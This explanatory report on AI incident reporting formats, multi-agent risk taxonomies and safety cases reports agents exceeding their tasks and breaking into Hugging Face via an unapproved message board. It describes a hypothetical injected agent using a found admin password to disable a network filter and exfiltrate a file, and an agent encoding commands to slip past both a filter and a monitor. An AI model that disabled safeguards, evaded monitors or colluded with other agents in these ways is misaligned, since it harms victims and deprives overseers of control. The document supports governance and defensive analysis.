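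The document is less useful to victims of an incident. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that none of the victims of recent incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services, but the complaint has some basis, because a victim usually holds only its own access logs and so cannot fill in a form about an agent's assignment and reasoning. This is another reason to let different reporters use different forms.

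### What "uninstructed" leaves out

The agencies explain in a footnote that actions count as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that somebody has deliberately hidden in the model. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as a command. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A company whose agent followed an injected prompt needs to protect it from hostile text, while a company whose agent exceeded its task unprompted may need to change how it trains or supervises the agent.

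Separate formats work less well when one incident involves both kinds of event. Suppose a company asks an agent to update some software and to stay within one project. An attacker has hidden a sentence in the software's documentation that tells any AI agent to send the project's configuration file to an outside address. The agent tries to send the file, but the company's network filter blocks it. The agent then finds an administrator's password in an old log, uses it to switch off the filter, and sends the file, although the attacker never mentioned the password or the filter.

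The agent was plainly instructed to send the file. Switching off the filter could count as either a control incident or part of the attack. The main definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent to take the action, and nobody told it to use the password, so this looks like a control incident. But the footnote covers actions "resulting from" an injection, and the agent would have had no reason to switch off the filter without the planted sentence. On that reading, the whole event was an attack, with no control incident.

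The footnote adds that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. An injection could still be a contributing cause, but in this example neither cause is primary, because the file got past the filter only because the planted sentence prompted the agent to send it and the agent improvised its own way around the filter.

The best solution is probably to classify each action rather than the whole event. The report would list the attempted transfer as instructed by an attacker and the use of the password as uninstructed, and note that the file left only because of both. The rejected transfer and the agent's reasoning would be the main evidence. A company that has to choose one label may be tempted to choose "attack", which makes it look like a victim and keeps the agent's behaviour out of the count of control incidents.

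Messages between agents also make it harder to tell whether an action was instructed. Some of the July agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because other agents had asked them to. Their actions were uninstructed, because another agent working for the same company is neither the operator nor normally an adversary. But if an outsider had planted the first request in one agent, and that agent had passed it on, the same message could have made the others' actions instructed. Someone reading only the last agent's transcript could not tell which had happened.

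An operator's mistaken instructions can also make an incident hard to classify. TechRadar describes tests at Anthropic in which models were told they were in an offline simulation, although a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the internet. If an agent is told to attack everything it can reach in a simulation and it attacks a real company's server, it has arguably followed its instructions. The agencies' examples of control incidents include the exploitation of a weakness introduced by human error, but that does not settle whether the agent's actions were uninstructed.

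### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

Technology companies have proposed their own channel for security events. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (4 August 2026) introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, wrote the draft.

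SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and look for controls that fail repeatedly. It would turn its findings into guidance, tests and detection rules that others could reuse. It is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports. But confidentiality does not by itself give legal protection to those who report.

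Its scope is broader than the word "security" suggests. Reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, the environments in which they run, monitoring, human operations and suppliers, for both open and proprietary systems. This would include nearly every condition behind the July breach, including how staff handled the alerts. Such a review could suit compound events better than the 2024 form, which records a single root cause.

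The announcement is much less specific about obligations. It calls for evidence-based recommendations but does not list the logs or other evidence members should keep. It includes a commitment to "timely" notification but sets no deadline in hours or days. A deadline would matter because OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, according to TechRadar.

The draft calls for independent oversight by people from across the AI industry and its users, so that no single vendor or sector controls the findings. Anyone could comment on the draft, but the announcement sets no rules for membership of the oversight group. It also does not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as contributors, although TechRadar reports that these four laboratories published about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October. They may have taken part as unnamed members of the alliance.

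In August 2026, SAFE was a request for comments, not a working system. Its purpose is also closer to information sharing than to formal reporting. Slides from a federal workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning. A formal incident report goes to a designated public authority.

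### NIST's plan for separate guidance

That workshop, on 14 May 2026, was also where NIST set out a plan to separate attacks on AI from harm caused by AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories:

- **AI cybersecurity incidents**, in which somebody attacks an AI system. Examples are prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data.
- **AI-induced incidents**, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Examples are hallucinations, criminal misuse and reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task.

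More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended the NIST workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November and listed an update of NIST's main incident response guide among its future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A of the guide for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The road map also provides for a separate document on highly capable agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, the subject of the October practices.

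MeriTalk notes that a technically secure system can still make unsafe decisions. A response team trained to expel intruders may be the wrong team to investigate those decisions. NIST also plans to examine what evidence people should log and share. But these plans are for guidance on handling incidents, and NIST has not committed to two reporting forms, or even to Part B.

Workshop participants did not agree on where to divide events. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a division between intentional and unintentional incidents. Someone who uses a chatbot to help build a weapon acts intentionally, so that division would group the event with data poisoning. Raunak and Cihon group it with hallucinations because the AI system was not the target. Participants also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's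 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. People who see a need for specialised guidance may therefore still want a shared record.

### Events that fall between formats

Reporters usually have to choose a form before they know what happened, and compound events are the hardest to classify. Hugging Face initially saw an intruder in its systems, and OpenAI later found agents that had exceeded their task. Both descriptions of the event were correct, but separate formats would have put them in different collections.

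Applying three of the definitions to five events shows how the categories overlap and where they leave gaps.

| Event | US control incident | NIST's proposed categories | 2024 security form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | AI-induced | Excluded, because AI carried out the attack |
| An agent in the UK test tries to insert malicious code, and the maintainer refuses | Yes, if significant | Unclear, because the working definition requires harm | Excluded, for the same reason |
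| An agent obeys a planted instruction and leaks customer data | No, because the action was instructed | Cybersecurity | Included |
| A planted instruction and the agent's own use of a password together cause a leak | Depends on the reading of "uninstructed" | Both | Included, but with no question about the agent's own choices |
| A recruitment tool marks down applicants from one district | No, because no agent exceeded its task | AI-induced, unless NIST limits the harms to national security and public safety | Excluded |

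Translation tables can help with some of this. The attempt to insert malicious code is a control incident in the US scheme, but the OECD would call it a hazard because it caused no harm. A table could convert one label into the other, so that an analyst comparing the two collections would not mistake different labels for a difference in safety. But the conversion loses information, because a near miss in the US scheme may also become a hazard, and an analyst cannot tell from the OECD label which it was. A table also cannot supply details that the original form never requested, such as an attack type or a blocked tool call.

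Supporters of separate formats can reply that one event can have several reports. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would file a control incident report, Hugging Face a cybersecurity incident report, and ExploitGym's maintainers a report on the benchmark's defective tasks. Each would describe the part they knew best in the terms their own specialists use, and the three reports would link to each other. The October document already allows for something like this because it recognises that a control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident.

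This is a good reply, and better than forcing a complicated event into one category, but it requires cases to move in both directions. *When it comes to AI incidents* recommends a route from safety reports to security reports when an apparent accident reveals a weakness attackers could use. The July breach went the other way, from a security report to a control incident.

Somebody also has to maintain the links between reports. Analysts would need to count linked reports as one event, because otherwise the most thoroughly investigated incidents would look like the most frequent.

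A link also shows only that two reports are related. In the example of the stolen configuration file, the security team could fully report the planted sentence and the AI team could fully report the use of the password. A reader would still need a further entry to learn that the filter had stopped the attack until the agent switched it off.

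## The view that risks should be classified by how systems interact

The separate reports on the stolen configuration file had no entry for how the two failures were related. Some researchers would make such relationships a main basis for classifying risks, instead of relying on the type of harm.

### The number of possible combinations

The first argument for classifying risks by how systems interact is that a list of risk combinations quickly becomes long. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into 24 subdomains, so a list of every pair would need 276 entries, and a list of every triple would need 2,024. In a cascading failure the order also matters, because a privacy breach that leads to fraud calls for different safeguards from a fraud that leads to a privacy breach. Counting each order separately gives 552 pairs and 12,144 triples.

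Nobody could write useful guidance for each triple, and most triples would have no recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database held 759 incidents in September 2024. Spread evenly, they would amount to only three for every eight triples, which is far too few to show whether any type is becoming more common.

A developer could keep only the plausible combinations, but would have to guess which ones matter. Even the full list would miss much of what happened in July 2026. The shared package service and the agents' mistaken belief about scoring helped cause the Hugging Face breach, but neither is a type of harm, so no pair or triple of harms would include them.

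Classifying by interaction adds a second question to a reporting form, with a short list of answers. A form with 24 types of harm and seven types of interaction has 31 labels but can distinguish 24 × 7 = 168 kinds of event. Analysts can also count all events with the same interaction, whatever the harm. For example, trading programs might copy each other until a price collapses, and recruitment tools at several employers might copy each other's rejections until some applicants can't get an interview anywhere. The harms differ, but in both cases somebody needs to stop the copying. A list of harms would put one event under finance and the other under discrimination, so whoever fixed the first problem might never hear about the second.

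An interaction can also become visible before it causes harm. When agents left notes for each other in OpenAI's package service in May, a reporter could have recorded that they were communicating through a channel nobody had approved, even though there was no harm to report yet.

### Agentology and the 17 systemic risks

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a taxonomy of this kind, developed at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute, with funding from the German research ministry. It covers emergent risks that are also systemic, meaning they could significantly impair a system of people and technology or seriously damage social values, assets or goods.

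This view rests on the working assumption that systems with similar structures produce similar emergent effects, and therefore similar risks. To draw and compare these structures, its proponents invented Agentology, a graphical notation with two types of diagram.

A structure diagram shows who interacts with whom. It uses separate symbols for deterministic agents, such as a thermostat; probabilistic agents, whose actions nobody can predict exactly; and humans, alone or in groups. Different lines show whether an agent passes on information, communicates and expects a response, or coordinates with others through a change in their surroundings, as traffic lights coordinate drivers. Other symbols mark triggers, effects and subsystems.

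A process diagram shows what happens over time. Each process is a box, and solid arrows link the boxes in order from left to right. A dashed arrow shows feedback, where a later process changes an earlier one. If several processes jointly produce something new, such as a price bubble, it appears on a higher level.

The feedback matters most. Darius and colleagues use a typology by Fromm from 2005, which sorts emergent behaviour by how the whole system influences its parts:

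- **Type I** has no such influence. A mechanical clock is an example, and Darius and colleagues consider this type irrelevant to interacting agents.
- **Type II** has feedback from the whole to the parts. It is usually stable if some feedback reinforces a change and some dampens it (IIa), and unstable if all of it pushes the same way (IIb).
- **Type III** has many feedback loops, often with reinforcement in the short term and dampening in the long term.
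- **Type IV** produces entirely new systems, such as life or culture, and falls outside the study.

Language models that learn from web pages can illustrate both forms of type II. The quality of the web can hold steady if people correct the models' errors before the next round of training, but if crawlers collect the uncorrected text, each generation of models may add errors that the next one learns.

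An Agentology diagram of the July breach would show hundreds of probabilistic agents, the package service between them, and OpenAI's on-call staff as a human agent. It would also show that the agents reached both each other and the internet through that service. The message board would be type IIb, because each success that agents posted drew in more agents, and little counteracted this for several days.

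The taxonomy itself has 17 risks in seven groups.

| Group | Risks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication | Agents exchange too little, overreact to changes in each other's behaviour, or develop ways of communicating that make the system fragile |
| Start-up | Initial signal propagation | An early error spreads and later decisions reinforce it |
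| Limit | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding behaviour; strategic misalignment | The system settles into a harmful pattern over time |
| Exit | Emergent distrust | Agents leave, and the system becomes less useful or collapses |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion | Some agents form groups or align their actions at others' expense |
| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory resource allocation | Agents waste a common resource or distribute it unfairly |
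| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour | Simpler risks combine into a larger one |

The groups follow different principles. Start-up and limit risks depend on timing, resource risks on what the agents share, and complexification risks on how other risks combine. A herd of agents that exhausts a shared resource therefore belongs in two groups, and Darius and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them. They also acknowledge that Agentology has a syntax but no formal semantics, so two analysts could draw the same system differently without breaking a rule. The vocabulary is useful, but it still needs rules before people can count events with it.

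### A price spiral in an electricity market

One of the study's two scenarios is set in a future electricity grid. Homes with solar panels and batteries buy and sell power through software agents. "Virtual power plants" pool many homes and bid on their behalf in the wholesale market. Above these are the national grid and the cross-border lines. Darius and colleagues assume that AI agents operate at every level, although human operators still run today's control centres.

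The trouble starts when several trading agents buy in response to an optimistic forecast for renewable energy. (This is an odd trigger, since plentiful renewable power would normally lower prices, but any signal that prompted several agents to buy would have the same effect.) Their orders push the price up slightly. Other agents and human traders follow price trends, so they buy too. The trade press reports the rise, and agents that scan the news treat the reports as a fresh signal. The price now depends more on this buying than on the cost of generating power. A power station failure or a wave of profit-taking can then bring it down suddenly.

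Collusion can develop as prices climb. One virtual power plant's algorithm raises its asking price slightly. A competitor's algorithm detects the change and follows, because it can keep its market share and earn more on each sale. The first algorithm learns that the increase was profitable and tries another. Customers end up paying as if managers had agreed to fix prices, though none has. These increases and herding are both driven by the same upward trend, so each strengthens the other.

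Darius and colleagues then add two more types of agent. Contrarian agents sell when the price rises too far above its underlying value, which dampens the swings. Manipulative agents buy small amounts to imitate the start of a trend, wait for the herd to follow and sell at a profit. The market now has both reinforcing and dampening feedback, which moves it from type II to type III. Bubbles of different sizes form and burst, and nobody can predict the next one.

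The taxonomy records herding, then tacit collusion, then chaotic negative behaviour, where a list of harms might record financial loss at every stage. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to future research, but the categories suggest where to look for remedies. For instance, a pause in trading could interrupt herding but would do little about two algorithms that have learned to follow each other's prices.

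### Failure modes, dimensions and stages

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three types of failure: miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to work together; conflict, where agents' aims clash; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a way that harms others. It also lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

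This classification separates what went wrong from why it was likely, which the German taxonomy often mixes. The three failure modes are also easy to remember. But which one applies can depend on which parties a reporter considers. For example, OpenAI's agents colluded with each other in July, while their relationship with Hugging Face was closer to conflict. Darius and colleagues consider this report the closest to their own work. They generalise many of its risks and add the risk that agents leave a system.

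A person can also describe a risk by answering a fixed set of questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

- **Intent:** whether the harm is intentional.
- **Competency:** whether a model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted.
- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is responsible, or the harm arises between several.
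- **Linearity:** whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether the harm affects mainly those involved or also outsiders.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Six of the questions have two possible answers and one has three, so seven questions are enough to distinguish 2⁶ × 3 = 192 profiles. The question about linearity draws on Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex, tightly coupled systems, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended.

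Chin applies the questions to six catastrophic risks and draws a pathway for each, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Companies adopt it widely, it displaces human labour, and people can no longer pay for basic needs or control their own lives. A pathway shows where somebody could intervene. In this case, Chin expects most interventions to come late in the pathway, because people want the capable AI that starts it.

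The profiles also show why a harm category can mislead. Chin describes cyber offence as a single-agent, linear risk that mainly affects those involved. The July breach involved hundreds of agents and reinforcing feedback, and it harmed an outside company. Anyone who filed it under cyber offence and copied the standard profile would get at least three of the seven answers wrong. The questions are also difficult to apply consistently. Chin describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table.

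These schemes mostly treat people as one agent among many, but Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) focus on them in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*. The paper reviews research on healthcare, journalism, education, management and defence, and divides human-AI collaboration into four stages: allocating tasks, interacting, giving feedback, and long-term adoption. Six clusters of risk recur across these fields: misplaced trust, cognitive burden, unclear accountability, loss of skills, misaligned goals, and anxiety or stress about AI.

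Ahmed and colleagues are most interested in how one cluster leads to another. A hospital might add detailed explanations to a diagnostic tool so that doctors can check its advice. Busy doctors may find the explanations exhausting and start accepting the advice without checking it. They then get less practice at diagnosis, which makes the next error harder to catch. Forcing them to stop and think first can help, but may increase their workload and stress. Someone who recorded only the final misdiagnosis would probably blame the model or the doctor, and might recommend even more explanations.

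| Scheme | What it classifies | Categories | How it might record the July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darius and colleagues | Emergent risks among agents | 17 risks in seven groups | Uncontrollable communication, and arguably strong coupling |
| Hammond and colleagues | Failures among agents, and what makes them likely | Three failure modes and seven risk factors | Collusion among the agents, conflict with Hugging Face |
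| Chin | Catastrophic risks | Seven dimensions, with a pathway from hazard to consequence | Multi-agent and non-linear, with effects on outsiders |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Problems between people and AI | Four stages and six clusters | Only the staff's response, with no obvious cluster |

These schemes are compatible, so one report could use several of them. A table translating between them would be harder to make, because failure modes, dimensions and stages of collaboration are different kinds of category.

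### The gap in EU law

A developer choosing among these schemes would get little help from EU law. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not define "agent" and the draft technical standards do not use the term as a legal category. Legislators deliberately regulated AI systems in general so that they would not have to update the definition whenever designers found a new way to build one. Agents still fall under the Act because they meet every part of its definition of an AI system.

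In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had still published no guidance specifically about agents, their use of tools, or behaviour that changes while a system is running. The AI Act's official help desk described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The draft standard on risk management would require providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, but these properties of a single system do not describe its relationship with others. Most of the drafts were confidential and subject to change.

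The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. According to Chin, it lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also treats "compounding or cascading" effects as one of the features that inform the choice of risks. On this description, the code considers possible cascades when choosing risks but does not sort the risks by how they combine.

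None of this obliges a provider to use a taxonomy of compound risks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers have to rely on the Act's general requirements, the drafts and their own judgement. Two companies trying to comply could therefore describe the same interaction in different terms.

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, such as customer service, recruitment and coding. They base the categories on an agent's field of use, its actions in the outside world and whose rights it affects, because these determine which laws apply. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, even if it has the same design as one that answers questions about deliveries. The categories describe agents individually, but they also tell providers to make a complete inventory of each agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Inventories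 from several providers would contain much of the information needed for an Agentology diagram.

### Evidence that interaction can cause harm

The case for these taxonomies is strongest if interaction can cause harm that no single agent would cause. Darius and colleagues describe a demonstration by Altmann and colleagues in which two agents that cannot communicate have to collect items in a small grid world. The agents chase each other when they should split up to cover more ground. In another version, each agent has to fetch an item from the other's room, and they often block each other in the narrow passage between the rooms. Neither problem could occur with only one agent in the grid.

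Shared resources create a more serious version of this problem. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the remaining stock doubles every month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and they grow back to 50. The next month, the agents try to take 75 tonnes again and empty the lake. Taking 15 tonnes would have been safe for any one of them if the others had taken less.

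Piatti and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can avoid this outcome. Their simulation, GovSim, gives agents a shared resource that they must keep using, and measures whether they develop and maintain sustainable cooperation. According to Darius and colleagues, Piatti's team tested 15 models. Only the most advanced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, partly succeeded, and even the best survival rate was below 54 per cent. Smaller and open-weight models failed within the first few rounds. The team tried some measures to improve these results, but Darius and colleagues still conclude that nobody should trust interacting agents with a vital shared resource by default.

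That is a sensible precaution, but the numbers come from models released in 2024 or earlier. It is also unclear how much of the failure came from interaction, because a weak model might have exhausted the resource even if it had managed it alone. The evidence from OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was mixed, since they shared tools smoothly but overloaded the package service.

Other experiments compare groups with individuals more directly. Erisken and colleagues found that they could not predict how a group of language models would behave by adding up the models' individual results. Ashery and colleagues had copies of one model play a game that required them to agree on names. Once a minority using a different name reached a critical size, the whole population adopted that name. Neither result is harmful in itself, but a developer who tested only one copy would not have discovered this threshold,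 and a small group of malicious agents might be able to exploit it.

Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as a real-market case of algorithmic collusion. They link it to selection pressures, meaning that competition can favour software that earns higher margins, and to emergent agency, meaning that several pricing programs can end up acting like one seller. Fuel retail is useful for testing this because some stations have close competitors and others have none. Better demand prediction could raise margins at both kinds of station, but collusion requires a competitor. If margins rose only where competing stations both used pricing algorithms, interaction would be the more likely explanation.

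Paudel and Das found a similar tendency when they simulated competing pricing agents for electric car charging stations. Their index of collusion without an agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate collusion. Darius and colleagues also cite, as an empirical example, the US case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case is weaker evidence that interaction between algorithms leads to collusion, because the collusion is only alleged and the allegation concerns a central company that used sensitive data from competing landlords. If the allegation is true, the shared supplier may explain more of the collusion than any interaction between separate algorithms.

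The best-documented market failure of this kind, the crash of 6 May 2010, predates language models. Leading US share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Chin recounts that investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and the subsequent selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The order came from outside the group of algorithms, but their reactions to it and to each other helped turn it into a crash.

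### Categories that rest on scenarios

Critics can fairly object that many of these categories describe events nobody has observed. Of the 17 risks in the German taxonomy, eight come from the two scenarios, six from a review of existing research, and three from examples that introduce the notation. The research behind those six is largely experiments and simulations. Darius and colleagues also used AI-generated summaries of papers in writing the review, although they say they checked the summaries.

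The second scenario shows the problem most clearly. Welfare agencies and citizens both use AI agents, and one agency's agent wrongly labels an applicant "high risk". Other agencies copy the label without the data behind it, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. The applicant faces more checks, and these uncover more small irregularities that seem to justify the label. People in the same position stop applying for benefits, and the agencies' software counts the fall in applications as a fall in need. Eventually citizens' agents withdraw from the system.

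Darius and colleagues call this analysis "explicitly prospective" and know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents. They base its early steps on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, did not tell people about their risk assessments, and could pass the assessments on to other agencies. SyRI therefore supports the claim that an early error can spread through government, but not the claims that agents can form their own norms or leave in protest.

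The other schemes have similar weaknesses. Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction, and none of the six pathways has a probability. Ahmed and colleagues say that the links between their clusters "remain largely untested", and that most of the research they reviewed comes from well-funded Western institutions.

Supporters can reply that a form needs some categories before the events happen. If people add "herding" only after the first case of herding, they will already have filed the early warnings under other categories. The message board at OpenAI supports this argument. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues warned that agents might develop their own communication and make a system more fragile, and OpenAI's agents did so the following year. But their scenario was wrong about an important detail, because it expected compressed signals that humans could not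 interpret, and METR's investigators could read the messages on the board.

A good compromise is to keep the speculative categories but label the evidence for each, so readers do not mistake a thought experiment for a known failure.

| Interaction | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved communication between agents | The message boards at OpenAI in 2026 | Observed with current agents |
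| Herding | The 2010 crash | Observed with older trading software |
| Tacit collusion | German fuel retail and simulated charging stations | A real market and a simulation |
| Mismanagement of shared resources | GovSim, and the package service outage of 4 July | Simulated, with one minor real event |
| Control of a population by a small group | The naming game | Shown in an experiment, without harm |
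| Agents leaving a system they distrust | The welfare scenario | Hypothetical |

Classifying risks by interaction also misses systems that fail together without interacting, as two monitors built on the same language model can, and better evidence would not fix this. Darius and colleagues use "strong coupling" mainly for agents that rely on and trust each other, not for agents that independently reach the same decision. Their welfare scenario mentions that models may agree because they share training data, but none of the 17 risks is a common-cause failure. A structure diagram could show the shared model if somebody thought to draw it, but a reporter who had only the list of categories would have nowhere to enter it. Any field for interactions therefore also needs an option for a shared cause.

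## The view that compound risks belong in safety cases

If a reporting form had an option for a shared cause, a reporter could record that two safeguards had failed together, but only after the failure. Supporters of safety cases want developers to look for shared causes earlier, while they can still change the design, and to describe them in an argument about one system.

The main reason is that compound risks depend on the details of a particular deployment. At OpenAI in July 2026, the agents' separation from each other and from the internet depended on the same package service. The same models and tasks would have posed a different risk if each agent had had its own package service, but a general list of risks would have the same entries for both arrangements. A category such as "common-cause failure" can prompt someone to ask about shared dependencies, but only a person who knows how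 the sandboxes connect can answer.

Writing an argument also commits a developer to statements that could prove false. For example, the claim that agents in an environment cannot leave messages for each other is false if one of them leaves a note, whereas nothing that happens could disprove the warning that agents may escape their environment. Whoever finds the note can tell which part of the argument has failed, and the developer can then change that part. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts this flexibility among the method's main benefits, because models, safeguards and people's understanding of both are changing quickly.

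### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the safety argument to a given context. An agent that is harmless offline may be dangerous with internet access, so a developer that changes the environment has to review the argument.

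Suppose a company trains coding agents in a sandbox with two safeguards. A filter checks each command against a set of rules and blocks dangerous ones. A monitor, which is a separate language model, reads the same commands and pauses the run before a dangerous one takes effect. A command does harm only if it gets past both. The company's safety case might contain four claims:

- **Top claim:** no more than 2 in 10,000 dangerous commands will take effect during this training run.
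- **Claim A:** the filter misses no more than 1 dangerous command in 100.
- **Claim B:** the monitor misses no more than 1 in 100.
- **Claim C:** the filter and the monitor do not miss the same commands for a shared reason.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the lower claims to the top one. Here it is the multiplication 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which leaves some margin. The evidence for A and B would be test results, and for C it might be a review of how engineers built the two safeguards. AISI expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence, including experiments, mathematical arguments, facts about the company and its customers, and failed attempts by a red team to break the safeguards.

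Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard.

| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to support | A "goal" in a rectangle | A "claim" in an ellipse | The filter misses no more than 1 command in 100 |
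| Reasoning | A "strategy" in a parallelogram | An "argument" in a rounded rectangle | Multiply the two miss rates |
| Support | A "solution" in a circle | "Evidence" in a rectangle | Test results |
| Condition for the reasoning to hold | Often an assumption, in an oval marked A | A side-claim attached to the argument | The two safeguards fail independently |

The last row matters most for compound risks. In GSN, an engineer can put independence in an assumption oval without giving any evidence for it. If it is drawn as a goal instead, someone has to support it or mark it with a small diamond, the GSN symbol for a goal that still needs work. An engineer using CAE can do much the same by giving the side-claim its own evidence. Neither notation shows whether the claim is true. AISI is unsure how much structure is useful for AI, since most of the important details will depend on scientific debate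 about experiments.

AISI distinguishes templates, which many developers could fill in, from sketches, which work out part of an argument for one safety method in detail. It expects a combination of the two to work best. The writer of a sketch has to guess at details such as the deployment environment and what the red team may do, but readers can find flaws in a sketch more easily than in a general argument.

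In 2024, AISI researchers and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, picks tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. AISI thought at the time that tests of ability were enough for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models were too weak to cause them. The July breach exposed a gap in any such argument based on testing one agent at a time, because agents on the message board pooled their discoveries and got further than a lone agent probably would have. The template would also need to include the claim that many copies working together can't do anything beyond the abilities of a single copy.

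### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose the filter and the monitor rely on the same software library to decode commands. An agent writes a command in an unusual format, the library turns it into harmless-looking text, and both safeguards let it through.

As with two monitors that share a blind spot, the danger depends on how many of the failures have a common cause. Reliability engineers call that share β. In their beta-factor model, two safeguards that each fail with probability *p* both fail with probability:

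βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If *p* is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, about 10.8 in 10,000 dangerous commands would get past both, compared with the two allowed under the company's top claim. Ten of those would get through because of a shared failure.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Commands that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

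Claims A and B are still true, and further tests of the filter or the monitor alone would not reveal a problem. But Claim C is false, so the top claim fails. Without a separate claim about independence, a reviewer could check all the evidence, find nothing wrong, and approve a system that is more than five times as dangerous as the company's limit allows.

The model also shows why adding a third safeguard, the obvious remedy, may help little. If all the failures were independent, a third safeguard with the same miss rate would cut the number of commands that get through by a factor of 100. But if it uses the same library, and a tenth of its failures have the same cause, the number falls only from 10.8 to 10.0. Replacing the library in one of the original safeguards would reduce the number far more.

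Proving claim C takes a lot of testing. To stay within its limit, the company has to keep β at or below about 1 per cent. Even if it found no shared causes among the filter's misses, it would have to examine about 300 of them to be 95 per cent confident that the true share was under 1 per cent. At one miss per 100 commands, that would take about 30,000 test commands. About three of the 300 misses would coincide with a miss by the monitor by chance, and somebody would have to investigate each coincidence.

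Even then, the result would hold only for commands like those in the test. An agent looking for a way out may find the unusual format and use it every time, which would push β towards 100 per cent.

### Finding the links before anything fails

A company can only write a claim about the shared library if somebody has noticed it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed with colleagues, is one way to look. It treats accidents as problems of control, so analysts can find dangerous interactions even when no part is broken. They work in four steps:

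1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

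In the coding example, the diagram from step 2 would have a line from the agents' commands to the library, and lines from the library to both safeguards. An analyst who asked in step 4 why the filter or the monitor might fail to block a command would trace both possible failures to the library.

STPA also covers the people involved. Stopping and resuming an evaluation are both control actions, so STPA can classify OpenAI's errors of 27 June and 7 July, and it would lead an analyst to ask what information the staff were missing. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and it doesn't show that an analyst in April would have thought of a message board inside a package service.

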